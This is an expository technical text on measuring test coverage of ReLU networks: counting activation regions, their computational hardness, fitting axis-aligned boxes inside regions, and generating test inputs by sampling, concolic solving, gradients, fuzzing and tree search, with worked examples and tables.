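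Growth of this kind drew attention to the number of regions as a measure of what deep networks can represent. According to Stargalla and colleagues, Pascanu and colleagues and Montúfar and colleagues derived the first bounds in 2014. A later upper bound, which Hinz and van de Geer quote, multiplies one sum of binomials per layer:

(number of regions) ≤ product over all hidden layers i of [C(n_i, 0) + … + C(n_i, d_i)]

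Here n_i is the number of neurons in layer i, and d_i is the smallest width among the input and the hidden layers before layer i. A narrow layer limits every later layer, because its outputs can vary in only as many directions as it has neurons. For Hinz and van de Geer's three-neuron network, the bound is 4 × 2 = 8, one more than the true number of regions.

The bound can be far too high. The last column of this table applies it to networks whose regions researchers have enumerated.

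| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Regions found | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent and Schwager, random weights | 2 | 10 + 10 | 166 | 3,136 |
| Vincent and Schwager, model of an oscillator | 2 | 20 + 20 | 248 | 44,521 |
| Vincent and Schwager, ten copies of the oscillator model in a row | 2 | 400, in 20 layers | 33,946 | about 3 × 10^46 |
| Balestriero and LeCun, random weights | 8 | 128 | 386,566 | about 1.5 × 10^12 |
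| Drammis and colleagues, image classifiers | 196 to 784 | 15 + 15 | over 100 million | about 1.07 × 10^9 |

With only two inputs, the actual numbers are far below the bound, especially in the deep network. Vincent and Schwager give N^n as a better rule of thumb, where N is the total number of hidden neurons and n the number of inputs. For their three networks in the table, it gives 400, 1,600 and 160,000, which are about two to six times too high but much closer than the bound. Hanin and Rolnick's 2019 paper *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* gives a theoretical reason. For networks with random initial weights, the average number of patterns grows roughly like N^n, regardless of depth.

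The rule of thumb is useful only when there are few inputs. For Balestriero and LeCun's network, N^n is 128^8, or about 7 × 10^16, which is far above the bound of 1.5 × 10^12. For an image classifier, it exceeds 2^N, the number of conceivable patterns, so it gives no information. The last row of the table is the worrying one for a tester, because those small classifiers have at least 9% of all conceivable patterns. The exact number of regions is unknown for the digit-recognition network with layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, but the upper bound allows about 1% of the 2^152 patterns, or more than 10^43 regions.

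Even a small number of regions can take a long time to enumerate. Vincent and Schwager's largest case was a network that models an aeroplane steering itself along a runway using camera images. It has only two inputs, the plane's sideways position and its heading. The walk found 93,298 regions and took 44 hours on a desktop computer. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a review, similarly concludes that ExactReach, an earlier method that tracks polytopes exactly through every layer, does not scale, because the number of polytopes grows exponentially with each layer.

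### Why there is no shortcut to the count

It is very unlikely that any formula can quickly give the number of regions without listing them. Stargalla and colleagues show that counting the regions of a network with a single hidden layer is #P-hard under all six of their definitions of a region. A fast method could therefore also be used to quickly count the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

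The proof uses an older result by Linial on counting the pieces into which hyperplanes divide space. The proof applies even to very simple networks in which each neuron compares two inputs. With three inputs and the sums x1 − x2, x2 − x3 and x1 − x3, six of the eight patterns occur, one for each way of ranking three numbers. For example, if x1 is at least x2 and x2 is at least x3, the third neuron can't be off. When the neurons compare every pair, the count is the number of rankings. For an arbitrary selection of pairs, it is the number of ways to decide each comparison without creating a cycle, such as x1 > x2 > x3 > x1, and no fast method for computing this number is known.

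For networks with two or more hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to decide whether there is more than one linear region. This result must concern regions defined by the formulas the network computes, because the question is trivial for activation patterns. With no limits on the input, any first-layer neuron with a nonzero weight is on for some inputs and off for others, so there is more than one pattern. Stargalla and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can estimate the number of linear regions even to within an exponential factor.

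These theorems are about the denominator of the score, the total number of activation regions, so they do not prove that full safety coverage is NP-hard. They also describe the worst case, and enumeration works for some small networks. But a tester can't rely on knowing the total for a large network.

An unfinished enumeration still gives an upper bound on region coverage. If the tests reach 1,000 regions and the algorithm finds 50,000 before running out of time, coverage is at most 2%, however many regions remain undiscovered.

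### How many regions a data set reaches

A data set can't reach more regions than it has examples. Drammis and colleagues trained each of the classifiers whose regions they enumerated on 36,000 images, 2,400 for each of 15 classes. Even if every image fell in a different region, the training set would reach less than 0.04% of the hundred million regions in the largest networks, which have only 30 hidden neurons.

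Examples can also share regions. Dingliwal, Pareek and Arora (2020), in *Finding Input Characterizations for Output Properties in ReLU Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict diabetes from nine measurements, such as glucose level and blood pressure. The network has hidden layers of 12 and 10 neurons, so there are 2^22, or about 4.2 million, conceivable patterns. The training set, which was 85% of 768 records, produced 127 of them, with about five records per pattern on average.

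The 127 patterns are 0.003% of the conceivable ones. The network's region coverage could be higher, but it is unknown because Dingliwal and colleagues did not enumerate the regions. The upper bound for a network of this shape, about 4.1 million regions, does little to narrow down how many there are. If only 10,000 exist, the training set covers 1.3% of them.

In experiments by Drammis and colleagues, networks with more regions were also more accurate, on both training images and new ones. Choosing a network with fewer regions so that the tests cover a larger share of them may therefore mean choosing a less accurate network. The networks tested were all small and trained on one task, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

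Most of the regions that contain no data may matter little in practice. The domain of a 784-pixel classifier includes every arrangement of grey values, and nearly all of them look like noise. Safety coverage gives a region of noise the same weight as a region full of recognisable digits.

### Smaller domains

The whole domain has so many regions that testers often look at only a small part of it. The number of regions in that part depends on how many neurons can still switch between active and inactive there. If each input can change by at most r, a first-layer neuron's weighted sum can change by at most r times the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

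In the neighbourhood of the input (0.6, 0.7) with r = 0.05, the example network's u1 stays between 0.2 and 0.4 and its u2 between 0.05 and 0.15. Neither can reach zero, so the neighbourhood lies in a single region. A neighbourhood of any size around the centre (0.5, 0.5) meets all four regions. In general, if only k neurons can switch within a neighbourhood, it contains at most 2^k patterns.

Interval bound propagation extends this calculation to deeper layers by passing a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network. The bounds may be wider than necessary, so the method can leave a neuron undecided even though it never switches. Zhang and colleagues use it for control systems in which a network's output marks which states are safe. They divide the domain into small cubes and list the possible activation patterns only in cubes that may touch the edge of the safe set, because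 regions far from the edge don't affect their question.

Vincent and Schwager saved work in a similar way with the ten copies of the oscillator model. They knew that the set of inputs they were looking for was connected, so the walk could stop wherever it left that set. The walk visited 2,735 regions instead of 33,946 and took one minute instead of 16.

A tester can also hold most inputs fixed. If only two pixels of a 784-pixel image vary, a first layer of 100 neurons divides the square of their possible values into at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 regions, compared with up to 2^100 for the full image. If only one pixel varies, the maximum is 101. Testing every one of these regions may be achievable, but the tests cover only images that match the original in every other pixel.

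### Other kinds of neurons

The method works for any network built from piecewise linear functions. Balestriero and LeCun list the absolute value, max-pooling and the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. Convolutional layers, common in image classifiers, need no special treatment because they also compute weighted sums.

Max-pooling outputs the largest of a group of values, so its state is the position of that value. A group of four has four possible states, compared with two for a ReLU. Each state adds three inequalities, which require the chosen value to be at least as large as each of the others. The regions are still convex polytopes, but the pattern has to record the state of every group, and ties need a rule, just as sums of zero do.

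A network with a smooth activation function, such as the GELU, generally has no regions on which its output is affine. The GELU multiplies a neuron's sum by the probability that a standard normal variable is below that sum, and its graph has no straight stretch. A tester could still record whether each sum is positive or negative, but inputs with the same signs would no longer share one affine formula. In deeper layers, the borders would also be curved, so a linear program could not describe them.

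Drammis and colleagues suggest approximating smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh, with straight line segments. With k segments per neuron, a network of N neurons has up to k^N activation patterns, compared with up to 2^N for ReLU. The regions are those of the approximation, so their coverage score applies to the original network only as far as the two agree.

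## Fitting boxes into the regions

Activation regions are polytopes, but safety coverage counts boxes. A region is a box only if each of its sides is perpendicular to an input axis, as in a first layer where each neuron depends on a single pixel. Most neurons in trained networks combine many inputs, so their borders are slanted relative to the input axes, and the tester has to fit boxes inside the regions.

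### Why a sloping side rules out an exact fit

No finite number of boxes can fill the triangle where only u2 is on without extending outside it. The triangle has corners at (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and its sloping side lies on the line x1 + x2 = 1. Within any box, x1 + x2 is largest only at the upper right corner, so a box inside the triangle can touch the sloping side only at that corner. A finite number of boxes can therefore touch the side at only finitely many points. Between those points are stretches of the side that no box touches, and next to each stretch is a sliver of the triangle that no box fills.

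With three inputs, the border x1 + x2 = 1 is a plane, and a box on one side of it can touch it along an edge. Finitely many edges can't cover a plane, so the argument still works. In general, the part of a box that touches a sloping side has at least one dimension fewer than the side.

An infinite sequence of boxes can fill the triangle, but a coverage score needs a finite denominator.

### Filling the example network

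The largest box in the triangle is a square of side 0.25, with x1 between 0.5 and 0.75 and x2 between 0 and 0.25. Its area is 0.0625, half of the triangle's 0.125. This leaves two triangles of the same shape, with legs of 0.25 instead of 0.5. The largest box in each fills half of it, so every round halves the unfilled area and doubles the number of new boxes. After seven rounds, 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 boxes fill 99.2% of the triangle.

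As with the earlier 16 squares of side 0.25, each box's top and right edges belong to its neighbours. The first square therefore excludes the corner (0.75, 0.25), where u1 is on.

The two larger regions each consist of a square of side 0.5 and another triangle with legs of 0.5. The unit square therefore contains two large boxes and four such triangles. After seven rounds, this gives 2 + 4 × 127 = 510 boxes and leaves 0.4% of the area uncovered.

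Full coverage of these boxes requires 510 tests. The last round alone added 256 boxes, each 1/256 wide, which together make up about 0.4% of the square. About half of the tests therefore go into a thin strip along the diagonal, even though f is continuous and has no jump there.

### Finding the largest box

For an arbitrary polytope, software has to search for the largest box. Suppose input i ranges from l_i to h_i within the box. An inequality a1·x1 + … + an·xn ≤ b holds throughout the box if it holds at the corner where the left side is largest. That corner takes h_i wherever a_i is positive and l_i wherever a_i is negative. Each neuron therefore adds one inequality on the limits l_i and h_i.

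*Largest Inscribed Rectangles in Geometric Convex Sets* (Behroozi, 2019) gives a model for finding the largest box in a polytope that needs only as many inequalities as the polytope has. It replaces a more obvious model that requires each of the box's 2^n corners, where n is the number of inputs, to satisfy every inequality. Clothing factories face the same problem when they look for the largest rectangle in a leftover piece of cloth.

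The aim is to maximise the box's volume, (h1 − l1) × … × (hn − ln). Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum and makes this a convex optimisation problem, in which every locally best solution is also the best overall. For the triangle, the lower ends are l1 = 0.5 and l2 = 0, and the upper ends must satisfy h1 + h2 ≤ 1. The product (h1 − 0.5)·h2 is largest at h1 = 0.75 and h2 = 0.25, which gives the square above.

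The search is this easy only because the sides of the box must be parallel to the axes. Behroozi notes that the problem is no longer convex if the box may be rotated, but rotated boxes fit much better. For two dimensions, Behroozi cites Radziszewski's result that every convex polygon contains a rectangle with at least half its area, though the rectangle may have to be tilted.

Axis-aligned boxes have no such guarantee. Suppose one neuron switches at x1 + x2 = 1 and another at x1 + x2 = 1.1. The band between the two lines has an area of 0.095 within the unit square. A tilted rectangle that runs along the band fills 95% of it. An axis-aligned box fits in the band only if its width and height add up to at most 0.1, so the largest one measures 0.05 by 0.05 and fills 2.6%. This share shrinks as the two lines get closer together.

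### Boxes in practice

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) extracted boxes from a trained network's activation patterns to use as explanations, not to measure coverage. They worked with one of the ACAS Xu collision-warning networks and looked for activation patterns that guarantee a particular warning. A box gives a range for each sensor reading, which is more useful to an aviation expert than a list of inequalities over 250 neurons. One of their boxes covers distances to the other aircraft between 31,900 and 37,976, together with ranges or fixed values for two angles and two speeds. Throughout that box, the network advises "clear of conflict".

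They computed 3,600 such boxes with a linear program that uses the same worst-corner inequalities but maximises the sum of the side lengths instead of the volume. The sum is easier to compute, but it doesn't penalise flat boxes. In the example triangle, the width and height of the square of side 0.25 add up to 0.5. So do those of the line segment from (0.5, 0) to (1, 0), which has no area. A linear program may return either.

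Of the 20 boxes that Gopinath and colleagues list, 18 have at least one input fixed at a single value. The choice of objective may not be the only cause, because they also limited each side of a box to the range of values in the data for that pattern. If every recorded input with that pattern had the same heading, the box had no width in that dimension. A flat box can still be a useful explanation, but it is as hard to test as a region without an interior.

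These boxes also don't quite meet the definition of safety coverage. The activation patterns used to build them cover only the first five of the network's six hidden layers, so a neuron in the last hidden layer can still switch on or off within a box.

Dingliwal and colleagues changed the objective to volume and used a convex solver when they fitted boxes for their diabetes network. A box with one side of length zero has zero volume, so this objective avoids flat boxes whenever the region has an interior.

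### Filling the rest

One box per region satisfies the definition, but a tester who wants to cover most of the input space must also fill the rest of each region. This remainder is not convex, so the tester cuts it along the sides of the box into convex pieces and finds the largest box in each. Applying this procedure recursively produced the 127 boxes in the triangle. With n inputs, removing a box can leave up to 2n pieces, one beyond each side.

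*Inner and Outer Approximations of Polytopes Using Boxes* (Torrisi, Bemporad and Filippi, 2003) gives algorithms for approximating a polytope with two collections of boxes, an inner one that fits inside the polytope and an outer one that contains it. Its stated aims, a small error in volume and a small number of boxes, conflict. In the triangle, each halving of the error roughly doubles the number of boxes.

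Only the inner collection is suitable for safety coverage, because outer boxes extend into neighbouring regions. The outer collection can still give an upper bound on the region's volume, and therefore on the volume that the inner boxes miss.

Torrisi and colleagues suggest octagons as a possible alternative to boxes. Shapes with sides at 45 degrees would fit the example network exactly, since its only sloping border is the diagonal. They would not fit a trained network whose borders slope at arbitrary angles.

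The space outside the boxes also adds work in verification. Gopinath and colleagues used their boxes to split up the proof of a safety property that a direct attempt had failed to settle in 12 hours. They proved the property for the known patterns in about an hour, then ran separate checks on the parts of the input set outside the boxes. The slowest of these checks took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

### Splitting the domain

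The tester can also find boxes without enumerating the regions first. The tester starts with the whole domain as one box and uses interval arithmetic to bound each neuron's sum. If no sum changes sign within the box, the tester accepts the box. Otherwise the tester splits it and checks the parts, stopping at some minimum size.

Take the box with x1 between 0.6 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.2:

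- u1 = x1 + x2 − 1 lies between 0.6 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.3 and 0.7 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.1, so the first neuron is off
- u2 = x1 − 0.5 lies between 0.1 and 0.2, so the second neuron is on

The whole box has the pattern "only u2 on". If we extend it to x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.3, the upper end of u1's range rises to 0.1. The range now includes both negative and positive values, so the tester has to split the box.

Starting from the unit square and splitting each undecided square into quarters produces the same 510 boxes after eight rounds, because the diagonal always runs from corner to corner of the squares it crosses. The remaining 0.4% of the area is covered by 256 mixed boxes, which each contain more than one activation pattern.

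These ranges are exact in the first layer but can become too wide in later layers. Suppose the example network had a second hidden layer with a neuron whose sum is ReLU(u1) − ReLU(u2). In the box where x1 and x2 both lie between 0.6 and 0.8, ReLU(u1) ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 and ReLU(u2) from 0.1 to 0.3. Interval arithmetic gives the sum a lower bound of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and an upper bound of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, which leaves its sign undecided.

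But the first output is lowest when x1 = 0.6 and the second is highest when x1 = 0.8, so these extremes can't occur together. Since both first-layer neurons are on, the sum is (x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − 0.5) = x2 − 0.5. Its true range is 0.1 to 0.3, so the neuron is always on. Interval arithmetic doesn't track that both outputs depend on the same x1.

Splitting the box at x1 = 0.7 solves the problem, because the interval for the sum is then 0 to 0.4 in each half. But the tester now has two boxes where one would have been enough, and the extra box increases the denominator of the score for a reason unrelated to the network.

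A better check substitutes the formulas, as in the last calculation. If every first-layer neuron keeps its state throughout a box, each second-layer sum is affine there, so its range can be computed exactly. If the second-layer neurons also keep their states, the same is true of the third layer, and so on. If any neuron switches, the box is mixed and the check can stop. This takes more arithmetic than passing intervals through the network, but it never rejects a box that has only one pattern, apart from rounding errors.

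Splitting takes much longer as the number of inputs grows. Zhang and colleagues searched along the edge of the safe set, using linear programs to discard patterns that do not occur but that interval arithmetic had not ruled out. For networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the search took 31 seconds with two inputs and over three hours with three. The two networks were for different control problems, so the number of inputs may not explain the whole difference, but Zhang and colleagues found that the number of inputs mattered most.

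Some methods can use mixed boxes. Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, cut the input set into boxes and compute bounds on the network's output for each one. They do this to show that a controller can't steer a system into a dangerous state, so it doesn't matter whether neurons switch within a box.

### Hundreds of inputs

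In high dimensions, even the largest box in a region can fill a negligible part of it. For example, with n inputs, the corner of the unit cube where the inputs add up to at most 1 has a volume of 1/n!. The largest box in this corner has sides of 1/n and a volume of 1/n^n, so it fills a fraction n!/n^n of the corner.

The corner is itself tiny when n is large, but much larger regions have the same problem. The counterpart of u1 for an image is a neuron that switches on when the average pixel value reaches 0.5. This neuron divides the cube into two equal halves. The largest box in the "off" half allows every pixel to vary between 0 and 0.5. Its volume is 1/2^n, so it fills 2/2^n of that half.

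| Inputs | Share of the corner filled by the largest box | Share of the half-cube filled by the largest box |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 22% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.036% | 0.2% |
| 784 | about 2 × 10^−339 | about 2 × 10^−236 |

(The last row gives fractions, not percentages.)

Recursive filling can't make up for this, because no later box can be larger than the first. With 784 inputs, filling even half of the half-cube would therefore take more than 10^235 boxes.

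Splitting the domain is no better. If the tester divides each pixel's range into four equal parts, the average pixel value varies by 0.25 within every box. This one neuron therefore has a fixed sign throughout a box only if the average at the box's centre is at least 0.125 away from 0.5. With 784 pixels, the average at the centre is almost always very close to 0.5, so fewer than one box in 10^18 qualifies, compared with 12 of the 16 boxes when there are two inputs.

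Boxes are therefore practical only when few inputs vary, as in ACAS Xu, which has five, or in a small neighbourhood of a chosen image where few neurons can switch.

### One set of tests, many scores

The tester has other options besides small boxes, which score 100%, and squares, which score 33%. The table lists some of them for a suite with one test in each region of the example network, at (0.2, 0.3), (0.6, 0.1), (0.4, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.7).

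| What the tester counts | Covered | Score | Share of the domain left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation regions | 4 of 4 | 100% | None |
| The largest box in each region | 4 of 4 | 100% | 37.5% |
| Squares of side 0.25 with a single pattern | 4 of 12 | 33% | 25% |
| All squares of side 0.25, including mixed ones | 4 of 16 | 25% | None |
| The 510 boxes | 4 of 510 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Inputs in steps of 0.1, grouped into boxes | 4 of 21 | 19% | None |
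| Inputs in steps of 0.1, one by one | 4 of 121 | 3.3% | None |

The simplest solution is to measure coverage by region, since recording a test's activation pattern requires no geometry. The denominator is then the number of regions, which depends on the network and its domain rather than on how someone cut the boxes, apart from the choice of how to treat regions without an interior. This number may still be impossible to compute, but any set of boxes meant to include every region has the same problem.

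A tester who prefers boxes can accept that some will be mixed and report their share of the domain's volume alongside the score. "33% of the single-pattern boxes, with 25% of the domain in mixed boxes" is much more informative than "33%". A test in a mixed box tries only one of its patterns, so counting the box as covered can hide an untested region.

Coverage also depends on whether boxes are counted or weighted by volume. The four tests reach only 0.8% of the 510 boxes, but those four boxes make up 62.5% of the unit square. Weighting by volume emphasises large regions, whereas a plain count gives the tiny boxes along the borders equal weight.

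The last two rows of the table use the fact that a computer can represent only finitely many inputs. If x1 and x2 can take only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, there are 121 possible inputs. Finitely many boxes can then follow a sloping border in steps and contain every input, with only one activation pattern in each box. For the example network, the smallest number of boxes that works is 21. Even an exact fit doesn't determine the score, because the tester could also treat each input as its own box.

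The score also depends on when the tester draws the boxes. The tester can draw a box around any test that is not on a border, small enough that no neuron switches inside it, like the neighbourhood of (0.6, 0.7) earlier. A tester who draws one such box around each existing test will always score 100%, however poor the tests are, so the tester has to fix the boxes before anyone chooses the tests.

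## Generating a test for each region and judging it

Once a tester has drawn the boxes, they can simply use the midpoint of each box as a test. Checking every activation pattern with a linear program also gives a point in each region. But most networks have too many regions to list, so the tester has to search for inputs with new activation patterns without knowing how many patterns there are.

### Random sampling

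The simplest search tries random inputs. In the example network, a uniformly random input has a 37.5% chance of landing in each of the two large regions and a 12.5% chance of landing in each triangle. To find the average number of samples needed to reach all four, take every group of regions and work out 1/p, where p is the group's combined area. Then add the values for single regions and groups of three, and subtract those for pairs and for the group of all four:

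21.33 − 13.33 + 5.49 − 1 ≈ 12.5

The triangles account for nearly all of this. Together they fill a quarter of the square, so it takes four samples on average to hit one of them and eight more to hit the other. If the four regions were equal in size, hitting all of them would take only 8.3 samples on average.

If a region fills a share p of the domain, random sampling takes 1/p samples on average to hit it, and about 3/p samples give a 95% chance of a hit. Of the 510 boxes in the previous section, the 256 smallest each fill 1/65,536 of the square, so random sampling needs about 400,000 inputs on average to hit all 256.

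Running a small network 400,000 times is still quick, but inputs with many dimensions are a bigger obstacle. Suppose a neuron switches on when the average of 784 pixels is at least 0.4. If each pixel is sampled uniformly from 0 to 1, the average is nearly always between 0.46 and 0.54, and the chance that it falls below 0.4 and leaves the neuron off is less than one in 10^21. A white digit on a black background has a much lower average and does leave the neuron off, so in practice uniform sampling will never reach the digit's region.

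In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) measured how much random tests can miss. They looked for pairs of similar images on which a network's output differs sharply, and recorded the change in output per unit of change in input. Among a million random pairs around one handwritten digit, the highest ratio was 3.23 and most were below 2. A directed search around the same digit found a pair with a ratio of 10.38. A tester with only the random pairs would have underestimated the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest such ratio, by at least a factor of three.

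### Solving for a test

Concolic testing, whose name joins "concrete" and "symbolic", alternates between running a program on actual inputs and solving for new ones. Sun, Wu and colleagues built a tool called DeepConcolic that does this for neural networks:

1. Start with one input, the seed, and a list of requirements, such as "some test switches on this neuron".
2. Run the network on the tests so far and cross off the requirements they meet.
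3. Find the remaining requirement that an existing test comes closest to meeting. For neuron coverage, this is the off neuron whose sum is nearest to zero, after a scaling that makes the layers comparable.
4. Solve for a new input that meets the requirement and lies as close as possible to that test.
5. Keep the new input if it is valid. Otherwise try again until the time allowed for that requirement runs out.

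Their requirements come from weaker criteria than region coverage, such as neuron coverage, but step 4 can also target a complete pattern.

When the solver is a linear program, it treats each neuron's sum u and output v as variables. One equation sets u equal to the weighted outputs of the previous layer plus the bias. The remaining constraints fix the neuron's state:

- on: u ≥ 0 and v = u
- off: u < 0 and v = 0

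To switch a chosen neuron, the program reverses that neuron's state and keeps the states of all neurons in earlier layers. The other neurons in the same layer and those in later layers can take any state, because they don't affect the chosen neuron. For region coverage, the tester can either accept whatever pattern results or fix the remaining states too.

The program then minimises the distance d to the seed. This distance must be expressible in linear terms, which rules out straight-line distance. Distance measured as the largest change in any one input works, because two linear inequalities per input keep every change between −d and d.

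In the example network, the seed (0.2, 0.2) gives the sums u1 = −0.6 and u2 = −0.3, so both neurons are off and u2 is closer to switching. To reach the region "only u2 on", the new input must satisfy x1 ≥ 0.5 and x1 + x2 < 1. x1 must therefore rise by at least 0.3, and the input (0.5, 0.2) meets both conditions at distance 0.3. The input (0.5, 0.4) is equally close by this measure, so a solver may return either.

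The region "only u1 on" has no nearest input. It requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and x1 < 0.5. If neither x1 nor x2 may rise by more than 0.3, their sum can reach 1 only at (0.5, 0.5), where u2 is on. The inputs (0.49, 0.51) and (0.499, 0.501) are in the region, at distances 0.31 and 0.301. The distance can get as close to 0.3 as we like without reaching it.

A solver that treats "<" as "≤" will return (0.5, 0.5), which has the wrong activation pattern. The usual fix is to add a small tolerance. For example, requiring u2 to be at most −0.01 gives (0.49, 0.51).

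Rounding can undo this. If inputs come in steps of 0.1, (0.49, 0.51) becomes (0.5, 0.5) again, and the nearest input that works is (0.4, 0.6), at distance 0.4. Digital images have the same problem because a pixel typically has only 256 possible values. The tester should therefore run the network on the rounded input and record the pattern that actually occurs. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (2021) recommends this kind of check for inputs that a linear program produces. It adds that inputs that miss their target may still be worth keeping because they can help explore the input space.

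### What solving costs

Sun and colleagues timed linear programs for three of their digit-recognition networks on a laptop. Each took between 0.49 and 0.94 seconds on average. Targeting a neuron one layer deeper adds one variable and two constraints for each neuron in the extra layer, so the programs grow slowly with depth.

For one of these networks, with hidden layers of 87, 33 and 62 neurons, sign-sign coverage has 4,917 objectives. One call for each would take about 48 minutes. But the largest classifiers that Drammis and colleagues enumerated have a hundred million regions. At half a second per call, one call for each region would take about 19 months on one machine.

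If the solver finds no pair of tests, this shows only that none exists for the earlier neuron states that the program has fixed. Sun and colleagues' statement that linear programming can return a pair whenever one exists is true only with those states fixed. In Hinz and van de Geer's three-neuron network, the solver can't switch on the last neuron if the seed turns both first-layer neurons off, but it can with a different first-layer pattern. The tester has to try other seeds before concluding that a neuron never switches.

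Solving for test inputs is slower than cruder methods but covers more of the network. In the comparison by Sun, Wu and colleagues, DeepConcolic started from one random image and reached 97.6% neuron coverage on a digit-recognition network, with a time limit of 12 hours. DeepXplore, the earlier tool from Pei and colleagues, reached 81% to 83% in seconds.

### Following the gradient

Linear programs become impractical for networks with millions of neurons. For such networks, Sun and colleagues use the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises a chosen quantity fastest.

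Their search looks for two tests that meet a sign-sign objective. It takes the first from a data set and makes the second by shifting the first along the gradient. If a neuron that should keep its state has switched, the search moves the second test back towards the first. Otherwise it moves the second test further away. It adjusts the step size as it goes, and after a set number of steps it tries another image. The search reached more than 90% sign-sign coverage on a network for small colour photographs. On VGG16, a large photograph classifier, they tried it on a sample of 2,000 objectives.

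A tester can reach a new region by following the gradient of a single neuron's sum. For u1 in the example network, the gradient points equally along x1 and x2. Starting from (0.2, 0.2) and raising both inputs by 0.1 per step, the search reaches (0.5, 0.5) after three steps, and u1 switches on. But u2 also switches on there, so the point is in the "both on" region, and the tester must lower x1 to reach "only u1 on".

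The gradient can also vanish. When both first-layer neurons are off in Hinz and van de Geer's network, the last neuron's sum is −1 for every nearby input, so its gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. Unlike an infeasible linear program, a failed gradient search doesn't prove that no input produces the pattern.

Fuzzing makes many random changes to existing inputs and needs no gradient or solver. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the coverage-guided form as a loop in which the coverage score helps decide which inputs to change next. For region coverage, a fuzzer would keep every input with a new activation pattern and use it as a starting point for further changes. Each attempt takes one run of the network, as in random sampling, but the search starts from real data instead of noise. It can still miss small regions.

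### The tree search of Wicker and colleagues

The 2018 search by Wicker and colleagues combines their two-player game with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that estimates how good a move is by playing many random games from it. In their experiments, the two players cooperate. The search works as follows:

1. SIFT, the image-processing algorithm, gives each prominent point a position, a size and a strength. The search turns these into a probability for every pixel, which is highest near strong points.
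2. A move consists of choosing a prominent point and then changing one pixel near it.
3. The search builds a tree of possible moves. Each position in the tree stores its total reward and the number of visits so far. The search extends the tree along branches that have a high average reward or few visits.
4. From each new position, the search makes random moves until the game ends with a wrong label or an excessive distance.
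5. The reward is 1 divided by the distance from the original. If the distance is the number of changed values, a game that ends after two changes earns 0.5, and one that ends after ten earns 0.1. The search adds this reward to every position on the path that led there.
6. After a set time, the branch with the highest average reward becomes the next move, and the search continues from the new image.

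The tester can stop the search after a fixed time, or when the best adversarial example has not improved for a chosen number of rounds, such as 10 or 20. On two images of handwritten digits, the search converged on two-pixel changes in fewer than 50 rounds. Completing the search is infeasible for large photographs, which have roughly 50,000^100 game states.

They got their most striking results on a network that had won a competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard photographs, with an accuracy above 90%. Each photograph has 37,632 input values. On 1,000 photographs, changing an average of 4.85 values changed the network's answer, and the search took 0.303 seconds per image. They also made the network answer green for every one of the roughly 500 photographs it had not labelled green, changing 3.23 values on average. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network label a red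 light green with 90% confidence.

The search looks for the nearest adversarial example. It does not enumerate activation patterns or produce one test per box, although Huang and colleagues say it does in their survey. The reward depends only on distance, so reaching a new activation region does not increase it, and a game ends at the first wrong label no matter how many regions remain. Even a complete search of the grid can miss a region, as the earlier four-point example showed.

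With limited time, the search doesn't always find the nearest adversarial example. On handwritten digits it changed 14.1 values on average, while an attack by Carlini and Wagner that uses the network's weights changed only 8.5.

### Which point in the region

Any point in a region covers it, but whether the test passes can depend on which point is chosen. The table shows five ways to choose a test in the triangle where only u2 is on. As before, f must be positive, and in this region f = 1.3 − 2·x1.

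| How the tester chooses | Input | f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the seed (0.2, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.3 | Pass |
| Centre of the largest box | (0.625, 0.125) | 0.05 | Pass |
| Centre of gravity of the triangle | (0.667, 0.167) | −0.03 | Fail |
| Furthest from switching any neuron | (0.75, 0) | −0.2 | Fail |
| Lowest f, with a tolerance of 0.01 on u1 | (0.99, 0) | −0.68 | Fail |

Concolic testing chooses the nearest point, which lies on or very close to a border. The drawback is that the output is continuous, so a test just across a border gives nearly the same score as its neighbour on the other side. In the example network, the seed and the nearest tests in the other three regions are (0.2, 0.2), (0.5, 0.2), (0.49, 0.51) and (0.5, 0.5). Every region has a test, but f is 0.3 at all four points.

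Points in the middle avoid this and are less sensitive to rounding. But neither the middle nor the border has any particular connection to the safety property. A tester who wants to find failures should look for the lowest score in each region, which a linear program can find easily because f is affine there. For a classifier, the tester minimises the margin, which is the gap between the chosen class's output and the highest output among the other classes. With ten classes, this takes nine linear programs per region, one for each of the other classes.

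In an image classifier, the input with the lowest margin in a region often does not look like a recognizable image. A linear program typically returns a corner of the region, and in a network with 784 input pixels and 152 hidden neurons, at least 784 constraints hold exactly at a corner. At most 152 of these can come from neurons, so the rest must be pixel limits. At least 632 pixels are therefore completely black or completely white, and nothing in the program makes them form a digit. The tester can prevent this by limiting the distance from a real image, but many regions then contain no permitted input.

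### Deciding whether a test passes

The example network's oracle works anywhere in the square because it only checks the sign of f. The outputs of the ACAS Xu collision-warning networks can also be checked across whole ranges of sensor readings, because engineers have written down safety properties that cover those ranges. Image classifiers have no such formula, since nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are, for example, a 3.

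The usual substitute relies on nearby labelled images, but researchers define it in two ways. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, a test passes if it agrees with at least one labelled image within a distance b. In the concolic testing paper, Sun, Wu and colleagues first discard any test further than b from every labelled image, then compare each remaining test with the nearest labelled image.

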